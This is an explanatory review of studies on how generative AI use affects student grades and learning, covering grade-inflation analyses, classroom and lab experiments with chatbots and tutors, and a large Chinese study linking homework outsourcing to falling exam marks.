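Universities hold years of grades for many thousands of students, but these can hide skill loss because they usually include homework, much of which AI can now do. If a student's exam marks fall by 5 points while AI raises their homework marks by 5, and the two count equally, the final grade doesn't change. A study of Chinese secondary students found that after they adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell.

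Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, examined 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. He used syllabuses from just before ChatGPT's release to work out what share of each course's tasks involved writing or coding, which AI does well. He compared how grades changed in courses with more and fewer such tasks. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, from a base of 44 per cent.

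That figure compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding with a course that has none. The average course was 24 per cent writing and coding, which implies a rise of about 3 points. Chirikov found no clear increase in A grades in courses where homework counted for little, but the increase was 16 points larger where it counted for more. Better learning should have raised exam marks as well, so he concludes that AI was doing students' work. He also checked courses with many oral presentations, where AI is less help, and found no effect on grades.

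Hausman and colleagues classed a course as AI-compatible if at least 40 per cent of the grade came from take-home work or presentations, and as incompatible if 10 per cent or less did. Grades in compatible courses rose relative to those in incompatible courses by about 1 point out of 100 in the first year after ChatGPT's release and 1.5 points in the second. But when they compared each course with a similar one from the other group, the second-year effect fell to between 0.5 and 0.75 points and was no longer statistically significant.

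The result also depends on when researchers classify the courses. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues point out that Hausman and colleagues reclassified each course every year, so a course could change groups. Suppose a lecturer who has always marked generously replaces an exam with an essay in 2023. The high marks move into the AI-compatible group and raise that group's average, even if no student has used AI. When Hausman and colleagues instead held each course's mix of assessments fixed, the second-year effect shrank by about three-quarters and was again not significant.

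Zumel Dumlao and colleagues avoided this problem by classing courses at a large Midwestern university according to their 2019 syllabuses. Their panel covers 138,386 students, but the pandemic complicates the results. Between 2020 and 2022, grades in courses with more unsupervised work fell by about 0.06 points on a 4-point scale relative to other courses. The estimated effect of AI depends on whether that decline was temporary, which the data can't establish. If it was, AI raised grades in a wholly unsupervised course by 0.010 points, indistinguishable from zero. If the decline would have continued without AI, the effect was 0.071 points and statistically significant.

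Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also put the three studies on one scale, where the step from a B to a B+ is 0.3 points.

| | Courses compared | Difference in grade change |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman and colleagues | At least 40% take-home work or presentations, against 10% or less | 0.04 to 0.10, depending on how marks are converted |
| Chirikov | Some writing or coding, against none | 0.03 |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | More than two-thirds unsupervised work, against about a third or less | −0.02 to 0.05, depending on the pandemic |

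These effects are small, and grades still seem to rank students much as before. At the Midwestern university, the link between admissions-test scores and grades did not weaken detectably more in courses with more unsupervised work. But that could also be the result if AI raised everyone's homework scores by a similar amount. None of the three studies can show whether students' skills fell, because AI may have helped with part of every grade.

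Hausman and colleagues came closest to testing skill. They compared the second-year scores of students who had encountered AI in their first-year courses with those of earlier students who had not. Students with AI experience scored about 0.9 points higher in AI-compatible courses. In courses where AI was little help, they scored 9 points lower before the researchers adjusted for differences between students and courses, and 0.5 points lower afterward, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Hausman and colleagues suggest that AI experience may undermine unaided work, but this result only weakly supports that.

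The 0.9-point gain may partly reflect skill in using AI well, which withdrawal tests can't measure because people take them without AI. A study that measured only unassisted performance could therefore find a loss and miss what people had learned about using AI.

### How an average can hide a large loss

Suppose each year of heavy AI use lowers a pupil's score by 2 points on a national exam taken without AI, and that AI spreads gradually. These numbers are again invented.

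| | 1 year of use | 2 years | 3 years | Never used AI | Fall in national average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | – | – | 90% | 0.2 points |
| Second year | 20% | 10% | – | 70% | 0.8 points |
| Third year | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 2.0 points |

By the third year, the earliest users have each lost 6 points, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 27th percentile if the standard deviation is 10. Yet the national average has fallen by only 2 points. In the second year it was down by less than 1, a drop that a slightly harder exam could explain. A flat average in the first years of a new technology is therefore weak evidence that it does no harm.

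The same arithmetic applies to gains. Hausman and colleagues found that having AI available raised grades by about 1 point in the first year. They divided that figure by the share of students using AI, since many weren't yet, and estimated a gain of 3.5 points per user. This estimate assumes that AI didn't affect the grades of students who didn't use it.

### A study that could settle the matter

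The most useful study would probably follow secondary-school pupils, who are still building the skills in question, for two school years. Researchers would randomly assign whole schools to one of three groups, so that pupils couldn't share tools with classmates in another group. One group would get an ordinary chatbot that gives answers, another would get a chatbot that gives only hints and feedback, and the third would get no chatbot from the school until the study ended.

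Some pupils in the third group would use AI at home anyway, so researchers would need to collect usage logs from the school chatbots and regularly ask pupils about their other AI use. They could then estimate the loss per user as well as the effect of being in each group. They would also have to record each change of model, since the chatbot would be very unlikely to stay the same for two years.

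Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, which means thousands of participants. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

16 ÷ (effect in SD)²,

which gives a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size. For 0.1 SD, that is 1,600 pupils. Finding out whether disadvantaged pupils lose 0.1 SD more than advantaged ones takes about four times as many, or 6,400, because researchers have to estimate the effect separately in each half of the sample. A good test at the start could cut that to about 3,200 by accounting for much of the variation in later scores. Pupils in the same school resemble one another, so the study would need some margin. About 4,000 pupils in each group, spread over 70 schools, would be a reasonable target.

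All pupils would take supervised tests without AI at the start, every six months, and three months after the chatbots were withdrawn. The tests would cover mathematics and writing, and include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problems. Small payments for correct answers would help separate lost skill from lost motivation. Pupils would also do some tasks with an AI that was sometimes wrong, to see whether they had learned from using AI to catch its mistakes.

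To see who loses, researchers would have to record family income and parents' education and occupation before the study began, and keep them separate from prior test scores. They would also need to record who had a private tutor, who paid for a better chatbot, and who dropped out of the study. If struggling pupils from poorer families left more often, the losses measured among the remaining pupils would look smaller and more equal than they were. Fan would also record language background and disability, because software that classifies pupils' chats may misread the effort of pupils with disabilities or different language backgrounds. Fan proposes that pupils be able to refuse to take part without penalty and that researchers, not teachers, control the chat data.

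To measure skill loss among workers, a firm that is introducing AI in stages could randomly choose the order in which its teams get it. Every few months, the firm could pay all workers to take an hour-long test without AI, which is much easier to accept than doing half their work without it. The firm could compare teams with and without AI only until the last team got it, so it would have to spread the introduction over a year or more. It would also need to know each worker's education, experience and pay from before the change.

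## What experiments find about learning with AI

Experiments on learning with AI have so far lasted between half an hour and a few months. In most of them, people do better work while they have the AI. Once it is taken away, people who practised with it sometimes score worse than people who practised alone, and sometimes better. The participants are usually learning something new, so a low score generally means they failed to learn a skill, not that they lost one.

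### A plain chatbot and a guided tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised maths with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. A control group used textbooks and notes. The material made up about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

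During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group 127 per cent higher. Everyone then took an exam on the same material without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

The 17 per cent loss is relative to the control group's average, which was low. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, or about 5 marks on a 100-mark exam.

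Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned a type of chatbot to each class, whereas people in the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues chose whether to ask for answers or hints. The Bastani comparison is therefore better evidence that outsourcing causes the harm. But its two chatbots differed in more than their hints. GPT Base sometimes got the maths wrong, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* describes pupils copying its flawed answers onto their practice sheets. Teachers had contributed to GPT Tutor, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, so its help was probably more accurate. Some of the harm may therefore have come from practising mistakes. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would remove that problem but also give pupils less reason to check the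 answers.

Pupils who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but they learned no measurably more or less than pupils with a textbook.

### Programmers learning on the job

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a larger gap among adults. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked 52 software developers to write two short programs with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then, without AI, took a 14-question quiz about Trio.

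The AI group scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the control group, or 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, although 4.15 points is closer to a gap of 15 percentage points than 17. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of them completed both programs, while four of the 26 controls ran out of time.

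The gap between developers who used AI and those who didn't was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers with AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
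|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the control group. This fits the idea that guided use is safe, but the groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions. The developers with the lowest scores worked hard, but they spent that effort repeatedly asking the AI to fix their code rather than trying to understand what was wrong.

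### Later tests and longer courses

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight away, but Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited 45 days. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. He randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT and told the others to avoid AI. Of the 85 students who came back for a surprise test, those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 per cent of the questions right and the others got 68.5 per cent, a gap of 0.68 SD.

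It is hard to know how far to trust an effect that large. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered the whole set, so many of the questions were probably about material the student had at most heard someone else present. Barcaui also didn't check whether the control group avoided AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. If some of Barcaui's controls did the same, he may have underestimated the harm. He suggests that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he tested knowledge of the material only once, so they may have learned less to begin with.

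The ChatGPT group also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65. This suggests that about two-fifths of the loss came from studying less, but the estimate is rough because the students chose how long to study.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 students in a mathematical proof course at Carnegie Mellon University. Some students were randomly given early access to two AI tools: a chatbot instructed to offer hints, and a program that commented on a proof only after the student submitted an attempt. Their homework scores were 2.6 points higher than those of the other students. On the next exam, taken without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for the previous exam, but the plausible range ran from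 5.6 points lower to 0.7 higher.

That result is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the tools were harmless. The estimated loss is about 0.2 standard deviations of the previous exam's marks, nearly the same as the loss from GPT Base, and the study was too small to distinguish a loss of that size from chance. Students could also use other resources for homework, so some of those waiting for access may have been using ordinary chatbots.

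Later in the course, when everyone had both tools, each extra 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam, even among students with similar earlier marks and confidence. Chen and colleagues recommend against using a chatbot as a tutor. The correlation is weak support for that recommendation, since struggling students ask for more help and the earlier marks may not fully capture who was struggling.

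Chen and colleagues' example conversations are more useful, because they show how hints can fail. The chatbot gave more and more of the proof to a student who kept demanding the answer. In both of the conversations they analyse in detail, the chatbot also made a mathematical mistake, once while trying to correct a student's different mistake.

The logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gives weaker evidence of harm. It tested 124 American graduates before and after 20 minutes of practice. The AI was simulated by a button that revealed the correct position of one object for a small charge. All the groups got faster at placing objects correctly. People with no help improved by 1.95 objects a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with help replacing practice, but chance alone would produce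 a gap as large as the one between no help and cheap help nearly one time in ten, even on a lenient test that counts only differences in the direction of harm.

In the final puzzles, the cheap-help group was about as accurate as the others but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had practised without help. The time difference is statistically clearer. People who spent more of their practice time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests made no detectable difference. If that pattern is causal, trying a problem first matters more than how often people ask for help.

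### When AI helped

Contractor and Reyes used the same model as Shen and Tamkin, GPT-4o, for the same length of time, 35 minutes, but got the opposite result. They asked 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in Vermont, to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They let a randomly chosen half use AI, and about 70 per cent of that half did.

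On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the control group got 56 per cent right and the group that had had access to AI scored 7 points higher (0.28 SD). A week later the difference was 4 points (0.21 SD). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100, so a lasting benefit is likely but not certain.

Cheating may explain part of the first result. Students with AI access were more likely to cheat during the immediate test, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded those who admitted it, the gain fell to 0.15 SD. They found no cheating a week later.

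Graders rated the essays that students wrote with AI access 0.34 SD higher than the control group's. When the same students wrote without AI a week later, their essays were still 0.24 SD better than the control group's, although that result is about as uncertain as the result of the later test.

These figures come from an October 2026 revision. In the July version, Contractor and Reyes reported almost the same immediate test gain, 0.27 SD, but found that AI access barely improved the first essay. They also classed 32 per cent of AI users as having AI do the work for them. In October, they put only 9 per cent in that category and classed another 27 per cent as mixing the two kinds of use. The essay results and the categories are therefore less settled than the main test result.

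Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students in a college physics course learned more with an AI tutor built for teaching than from active classroom teaching, in which students work on problems instead of just listening to a lecture. This was a demanding comparison because the alternative was good teaching. But the tutor was carefully designed, so the result is weak evidence of how well students learn with an ordinary chatbot.

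### AI as tutor and ghostwriter

Contractor and Reyes explain the mixed results with a model in which AI can both teach students and do their work. A student divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing, and tries to get the highest value of

a × knowledge + b × essay quality − cost of effort,

where a is how much the student cares about learning and b is how much the student cares about the essay. Without AI, both kinds of effort build knowledge, and knowledge improves the essay. Even someone who cares only about the grade therefore has to learn something.

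An AI tutor helps a student learn more from each minute of reading, which also gives the student a reason to read more. But if AI writes the student's essay, the essay's quality no longer depends on what the student does. A student who wanted a good essay then has less reason to write or even to read. Tutoring also becomes less useful to the student, because knowing more no longer improves the essay.

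The average effect of AI on learning depends on how many students use it as a tutor and how many have it write for them. Suppose a student learns 20 facts without AI, 25 with AI as a tutor and 12 when AI writes the essay. If 30 out of every 100 students have AI write the essay and the rest use it as a tutor, the class averages about 21 facts and AI appears to help. If 50 have AI write the essay, the average is 18.5 and AI appears to do harm.

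In the model, students outsource when the AI's essay is good enough compared with their own, and they are less likely to do so if they value learning. This could explain why two experiments with the same chatbot had such different results. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct test answer, with prizes of $100. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could.

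The two experiments also tested different kinds of knowledge. A student can read ChatGPT's explanation of carbon capture and then answer questions about it, but people learn debugging largely by getting stuck. Students in the Turkish school and the proof course also had to solve problems on their exams, which may be why AI did not help there. Barcaui's results don't fit this explanation well, because he tested students' understanding of concepts and still found a large loss.

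Contractor and Reyes designed the model to account for their own main results, so those results can't confirm it. But the model also predicts that students who outsource their essays to AI will lose their advantage when they have to write without it. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group of AI users and the whole control group.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test, same day | Essay, AI allowed | Test, a week later | Essay without AI, a week later |
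|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided use | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Outsourcing | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

As predicted, the outsourcing students' essays went from much better than the control group's to slightly worse, but there were only seven of these students. The results of the students who did both are harder to explain, because they did at least as well as the guided users on every measure even though an AI detector flagged more than half of the text in their first essays. Perhaps having AI write part of an essay does little harm to someone who also asks it to explain the subject, or perhaps these students were more capable to start with.

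Experiments that randomly steer people towards guided use are a better test. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, including the Turkish one, people steered towards guided use later did better without AI than people who had used the same AI freely, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The largest difference came from Hou and colleagues (2026), who had 95 undergraduates study construction engineering. Students who used AI with a structured set of prompts learned far more than those who had only lecture slides, while students who used AI without guidance learned about as much as the slides group.

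The other two found no benefit. Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared a hint-giving tutor with ordinary ChatGPT among programming students in Munich, and neither group learned more than students without AI. Franco and colleagues (2026) gave students at the University of Nottingham written advice on using ChatGPT to learn Esperanto. The students pasted in fewer questions but did no better on the exam.

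This is reasonably good evidence that outsourcing reduces learning. The evidence that AI tutoring adds to learning is more mixed. If it does, students using a tutor that discourages outsourcing should learn more than students without AI, but those using GPT Tutor or the Munich tutor did not. Two larger trials are more encouraging. Google's LearnLM Team (2026) found a gain of 0.26 SD among 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone after eight weeks of maths lessons that included Gemini's Guided Learning feature, though Google was testing its own product. De Simone and colleagues (2025) found a gain of 0.24 SD in English among 759 secondary pupils in Nigeria. Teachers guided the AI sessions, which took place after school, so extra teaching may explain some of the gain.

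The time students spend working also matters. Contractor and Reyes kept students in a laboratory where they had little else to do, and both groups worked for about 33 minutes. The AI group spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, students can use AI to finish early, as Barcaui's students did. Franco and colleagues' students attempted fewer practice questions when they had AI, and in a study of Chinese secondary students the losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. The gain at Middlebury therefore applies to students who work as long as they would have without AI. Students who stop early may learn less about the subject, but they could still learn more overall if they use the saved time to learn something else. Barcaui did not measure how his students used the time they saved.

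### The pooled evidence

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised experiments, not counting their own, in which students took a test without AI and the control group had no AI at any stage. AI access raised scores by an average of 0.19 SD (plausible range 0.08 to 0.29). The earlier meta-analysis of ChatGPT studies found a much larger effect of 0.7 SD, but Yan and colleagues think it mostly measured assisted performance.

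Even an average of 0.19 SD may be too high. The pool covers only students, so it excludes Shen and Tamkin's developers. Barcaui's experiment appears to meet the criteria but was left out, possibly because he didn't monitor his control group. Including his 85 students would lower the average somewhat, but not close to zero.

The smaller studies report larger gains. Six of the seven studies with fewer than 200 participants have at least one estimate of 0.4 SD or more, while none of the four with more than 500 has one above 0.26 SD. Publication bias, in which small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, would produce this pattern. The pattern could also arise because several of the small studies were of medical or dental students and may have used AI in ways that suit medical and dental training.

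Broader meta-analyses are less reliable. In 2026 a journal retracted a 2025 meta-analysis of AI and learning, and a review of meta-analyses in this field found publication bias and extreme variation between studies. When results vary that much, the average is a poor predictor of what will happen in any particular classroom.

Comparing studies has not explained much of the variation either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant differences by subject, length of study, type of task or version of the AI model. These factors may still matter, because the effect of any one of them can be hard to detect when studies differ in many ways at once. Bastani and colleagues could see the contrast between GPT Base and GPT Tutor because they tested both on the same maths in the same school.

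## What happened to students who adopted AI on their own

In the experiments, researchers chose the AI, set the tasks and finished within a few months. Outside experiments, students choose their own tools, decide which homework to use them on and may continue for years. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) tracked the marks of pupils who adopted AI on their own in one county in central China. Its data cover 26,811 pupils, aged about 12 to 18, over 30 months of school between September 2022 and June 2025. Evidence of this kind is scarce. A Stanford review cited in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) found credible causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in education.

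Pupils who started using AI got much higher homework marks and much lower exam marks. AI probably lowered their exam marks, though perhaps by less than Strömberg and colleagues estimate.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

The county has more than a million people and a GDP per head of just under $6,000. Pupils there do their main homework at weekends on a digital platform, which records when they open and submit each assignment. They also sit monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects, which measure their unassisted performance.

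In June 2025 the local education bureau asked pupils at nine schools when they had first used AI, and more than 96 per cent gave usable answers. About 80 per cent had used it by then. Few had started before 2024, and adoption sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. Pupils used AI most often for mathematics and English.

Strömberg and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare pupils who took up AI with pupils who never did. Before the first group took it up, the two groups had almost the same average marks, and these averages moved together from month to month. Afterwards, the averages quickly diverged.

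The table gives changes in marks as percentages of the average mark for pupils not using AI. The first four rows describe pupils who had used AI for about six months or more.

| | Change after taking up AI |
|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 64 minutes to 45 |
| Monthly exams | −20% |
| County-wide exams | −23% |
| High-school entrance exam, all users | −7% |
| High-school entrance exam, users of two years or more | −24% |
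| College entrance exam, all users | −7% |
| College entrance exam, users of two years or more | −18% |

Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 and 18 per cent lower on the entrance exams. The average user scored 7 per cent lower, and the fall across all pupils, including those who never used AI, was even smaller. Riley's opening summary incorrectly gives the 24 and 18 per cent figures as the fall in overall student performance.

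Monthly exam marks fell most in social sciences such as politics and geography, by an average of 27 per cent. They fell by about 22 per cent in mathematics and the sciences, 17 per cent in English and 9 per cent in Chinese. Most experiments have tested mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects where pupils' marks fall most.

### Why entrance-exam marks fell more slowly

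Monthly exam marks hardly moved in the first month of AI use, then declined for about six months and levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the decline was gradual because pupils needed time to learn how to get AI to do their homework, which fits the steady fall in the time they spent on it. They also suggest that pupils fell further behind as they did more of the course with AI, since someone who hasn't understood one topic will struggle with the next.

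In the Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, pupils fell behind within a single 90-minute session. Strömberg and colleagues think this is because the researchers had already loaded the homework questions into the chatbot, so pupils could start copying answers immediately.

The entrance exams cover several years of lessons, including those a pupil took before using AI. Suppose an exam covers three years equally, and a pupil learns a fifth less from lessons taken while using AI. After six months of use, a sixth of the material is affected, and the pupil's mark is about 3 per cent lower. After two years it is about 13 per cent lower. A monthly exam covers only recent lessons, so it soon tests almost entirely material taught while the pupil was using AI.

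This explains why the entrance-exam losses took longer to appear, but not why they became so large. By the same reasoning, two-year users should have lost less on the entrance exams than on the monthly ones, because they had learned some of the material without AI, but they lost more. In June 2025, two-year users in the final year of lower secondary school were down 21 per cent on the monthly exams and 24 per cent on the entrance exam. Those finishing upper secondary school were down 14 and 18 per cent. Entrance exams include harder questions that combine several topics, so gaps in knowledge may lose students more marks there. But the entrance-exam estimates are also less reliable than the monthly ones.

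The main weakness is that each pupil took the relevant entrance exam only once, so Strömberg and colleagues could not check whether users' and non-users' marks on it had followed parallel trends before the users started using AI. They compared each pupil's entrance mark with the mark on an ordinary exam taken before the pupil started using AI. It helps their case that, among pupils now finishing upper secondary school, future users and non-users had scored almost exactly the same on the high-school entrance exam in June 2022. The losses also fell on much the same subjects in both kinds of exam, which would be a strange coincidence if something unrelated to AI were lowering the entrance marks.

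### What pupils did with their homework

Strömberg and colleagues inferred outsourcing from the time pupils took on assignments, because they did not see the pupils' chats with AI. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. More than half of the AI users finished faster, got very high marks on the assignment and did very badly in exams. Their homework marks were about the same as chatbots' scores on similar questions.

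The researchers counted anyone who averaged under 50 minutes as outsourcing and anyone under 45 as outsourcing fully. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent were outsourcing by this measure, including 50 per cent who were outsourcing fully. Pupils who took between 45 and 50 minutes had lower homework marks and higher exam marks than the fastest group, which suggests they did some of the work themselves.

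Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest homework marks tended to have the lowest exam marks, so a teacher who saw only the homework would have misjudged which of these students would do well in the exam.

The remaining fifth of longer-term users spent roughly 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment. Their exam marks matched those of non-users who spent as long, but their homework marks were higher, so they probably did use AI for homework. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduces the time most pupils spend learning, but not how much they learn in the time they do spend.

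Studying less was a large part of what happened to pupils after they took up AI. Riley's earlier version of the article, *the 50 percent problem*, quotes the Google researcher Blake Richards, who argued that AI users do as well as other students or better "if you control for how long students spend studying". Riley replies that this control erases the main finding. He is right, because comparing only those who kept studying leaves out most of the people who were harmed.

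Even the pupils who kept up their homework time probably lost something. Non-users averaged 64 minutes, and those who spent less time did worse in exams. If an AI user who spends 55 minutes does as well as a non-user who spends 55 minutes, that AI user is probably scoring below average, whereas these users' marks were about average before they took up AI. Almost none of them spent longer than the typical non-user. Strömberg told Riley that only four of the pupils who had used AI for more than five months ever spent more than 65 minutes.

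Requiring the other users to spend longer might help, but the study can't establish that. If some pupils kept working because their parents were watching, closer supervision could help the rest. If those pupils had instead worked out how to learn with AI, the others might spend the extra time without learning much more.

Heavier users also lost more. Pupils who reported using AI for no more than an hour a week scored 5 per cent lower on their monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more scored 30 per cent lower. This supports the idea that AI caused the losses, but pupils chose their own hours and reported them only once, at the end. A pupil who had lost interest in school might have used AI more and also revised less.

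### Other explanations for the fall

A sudden problem at home could lead a pupil to start using AI and to do worse in exams. Gabriel Demombynes raises this possibility in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, where he calls the study careful and rigorous. Many parents in parts of China move away for work, and their children's school results suffer. If some of those children turned to AI when their parents left, the study's estimate of AI's effect would include losses that the separation caused.

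Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fall this far for other reasons. They say that only five pupils who were not using AI saw their average fall by more than 20 per cent over six months. Hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so pupils in trouble would mostly have been non-users. Demombynes accepts that problems at home probably played only a minor role, and this seems right. The exact count is unclear, though, because the figure of five doesn't fit with a note to one of the paper's graphs, which lists only four cases, out of 212,370, in which a non-user's average fell by even 12 per cent.

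Teachers set and mark the monthly exams themselves, and might have made them easier as pupils fell behind. The loss was slightly larger on the county-wide exams, which avoid this problem because all pupils in a year group answer the same questions. Non-users did no worse in classes where more pupils used AI, which suggests that AI users did not distract their classmates. Such distraction would have lowered the non-users' marks and hidden some of the harm.

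The starting dates are a weaker point, because pupils reported them from memory, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each app, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that errors in the dates can't have created the result. If pupils had given dates that were too late, their marks would have started falling before the reported date, but the marks didn't. Dates that were too early would make the fall look more gradual than it was, without changing the eventual loss.

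That reply fits most of the data, but not the earliest users. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that the loss after five months of use was about 25 per cent in early 2023 and 16 per cent by June 2025. Pupils who said they started in October 2022 followed a similar path, so the loss didn't shrink simply because different kinds of pupils took up AI later. The researchers suggest that pupils or teachers gradually adapted.

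But a pupil with five months' experience in February 2023 would have started using AI in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Even after its release, people in mainland China could reach it only by getting around a ban, and Doubao, which became one of the most popular chatbots among these pupils, did not appear until August 2023. The pupils were mostly about 12 or 15 years old. It is hard to see what they could have used to outsource homework in seven or nine subjects, or why they would have lost more than later pupils with far better tools. Misreported start dates don't explain this, because pupils who really started later than they said should have lost less by February.

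It is therefore doubtful that the loss shrank, since the apparent decline depends on the high starting figure. The entrance-exam losses of 18 and 24 per cent are also doubtful, because those pupils must have started using AI by June 2023, when few of their classmates used it. Even if the loss did shrink up to 2025, it may not continue to shrink. Riley points out that companies are now marketing to students AI agents that complete whole assignments and require even less effort.

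### Whether the loss could be so large

Pupils in the county spend about 42 to 44 hours a week learning, including 35 in class. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week. That is only 5 or 6 per cent of their total learning time, but their exam marks fell by 20 per cent.

The researchers give several reasons why saving a little time on homework could do so much damage. Homework makes pupils retrieve and apply what they have learned, which psychologists have found teaches more than spending the same time rereading. Pupils who have practised one lesson also absorb the next one better, so skipping homework could make class time less useful. And pupils who outsource weekend homework probably outsource weekday exercises too, which the platform's timings don't cover. These reasons are all plausible, but the study doesn't measure any of them. To explain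 the damage, they would together have to make losing an hour of homework three or four times as harmful as losing an average hour of study.

The loss looks even larger when measured against the spread of pupils' marks. At 1.4 standard deviations (SD), it would move a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 8th percentile. Demombynes calls this extraordinarily large by the standards of education research and compares it with the 0.31 SD gain found in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

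Part of the explanation is that Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's marks across all subjects. A pupil who does badly in history may do well in physics, so averages vary less between pupils than marks in a single subject. The same fall in marks therefore amounts to more SDs. Measured by subject, the losses in SDs are about half as large. In mathematics, marks fell by 22 per cent, or 0.84 SD, which would take an average pupil to about the 20th percentile.

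Strömberg and colleagues describe this as similar to the 17 per cent loss in the Turkish experiment. The percentages are similar, but a percentage of the average mark depends heavily on how hard the exam was. In SDs, the Turkish loss was only 0.19, less than a quarter of the Chinese one. Months of outsourcing should do more harm than a few practice sessions, so the larger Chinese loss is not surprising, but the two studies agree only on the direction of the effect.

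The marks also look odd. Strömberg and colleagues say that averaging over seven to nine subjects roughly halved the spread. With eight subjects that vary about equally, this requires a correlation of about 0.14 between a pupil's marks in different subjects, where 0 would mean no relationship. Pupils who are good at one subject are usually good at others, and at a more typical correlation of 0.6, averaging would cut the spread by only about a fifth. Yet the averages were remarkably steady, since non-users almost never dropped by 12 per cent.

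Upper secondary schools select pupils by exam, which narrows the range of ability and could explain some of the low correlation, but the lower secondary schools in the data don't select this way. Strömberg and colleagues don't discuss the pattern. Other researchers would need the individual marks to find out whether it has an ordinary explanation. Until that is known, the 1.4 SD figure should not be treated as a reliable measure of the harm.

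Strömberg and colleagues multiply the loss per user by the share of pupils using AI to calculate its effect on the average exam mark across all the county's pupils. They find that AI lowered this average by 3.4 per cent over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9 per cent by June 2025. They suggest that schools were slow to react because the early fall was small. Individual teachers could also miss the effect, because each usually sees a pupil's marks in only one subject, where drops of 20 per cent are fairly common even without AI.

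By 2025, though, a loss of nearly 10 per cent should have been easy to notice. If the estimate is right, the county's entrance-exam results should have worsened compared with those of counties in the same province where fewer pupils used AI. Strömberg and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### Time spent on word problems in the United States

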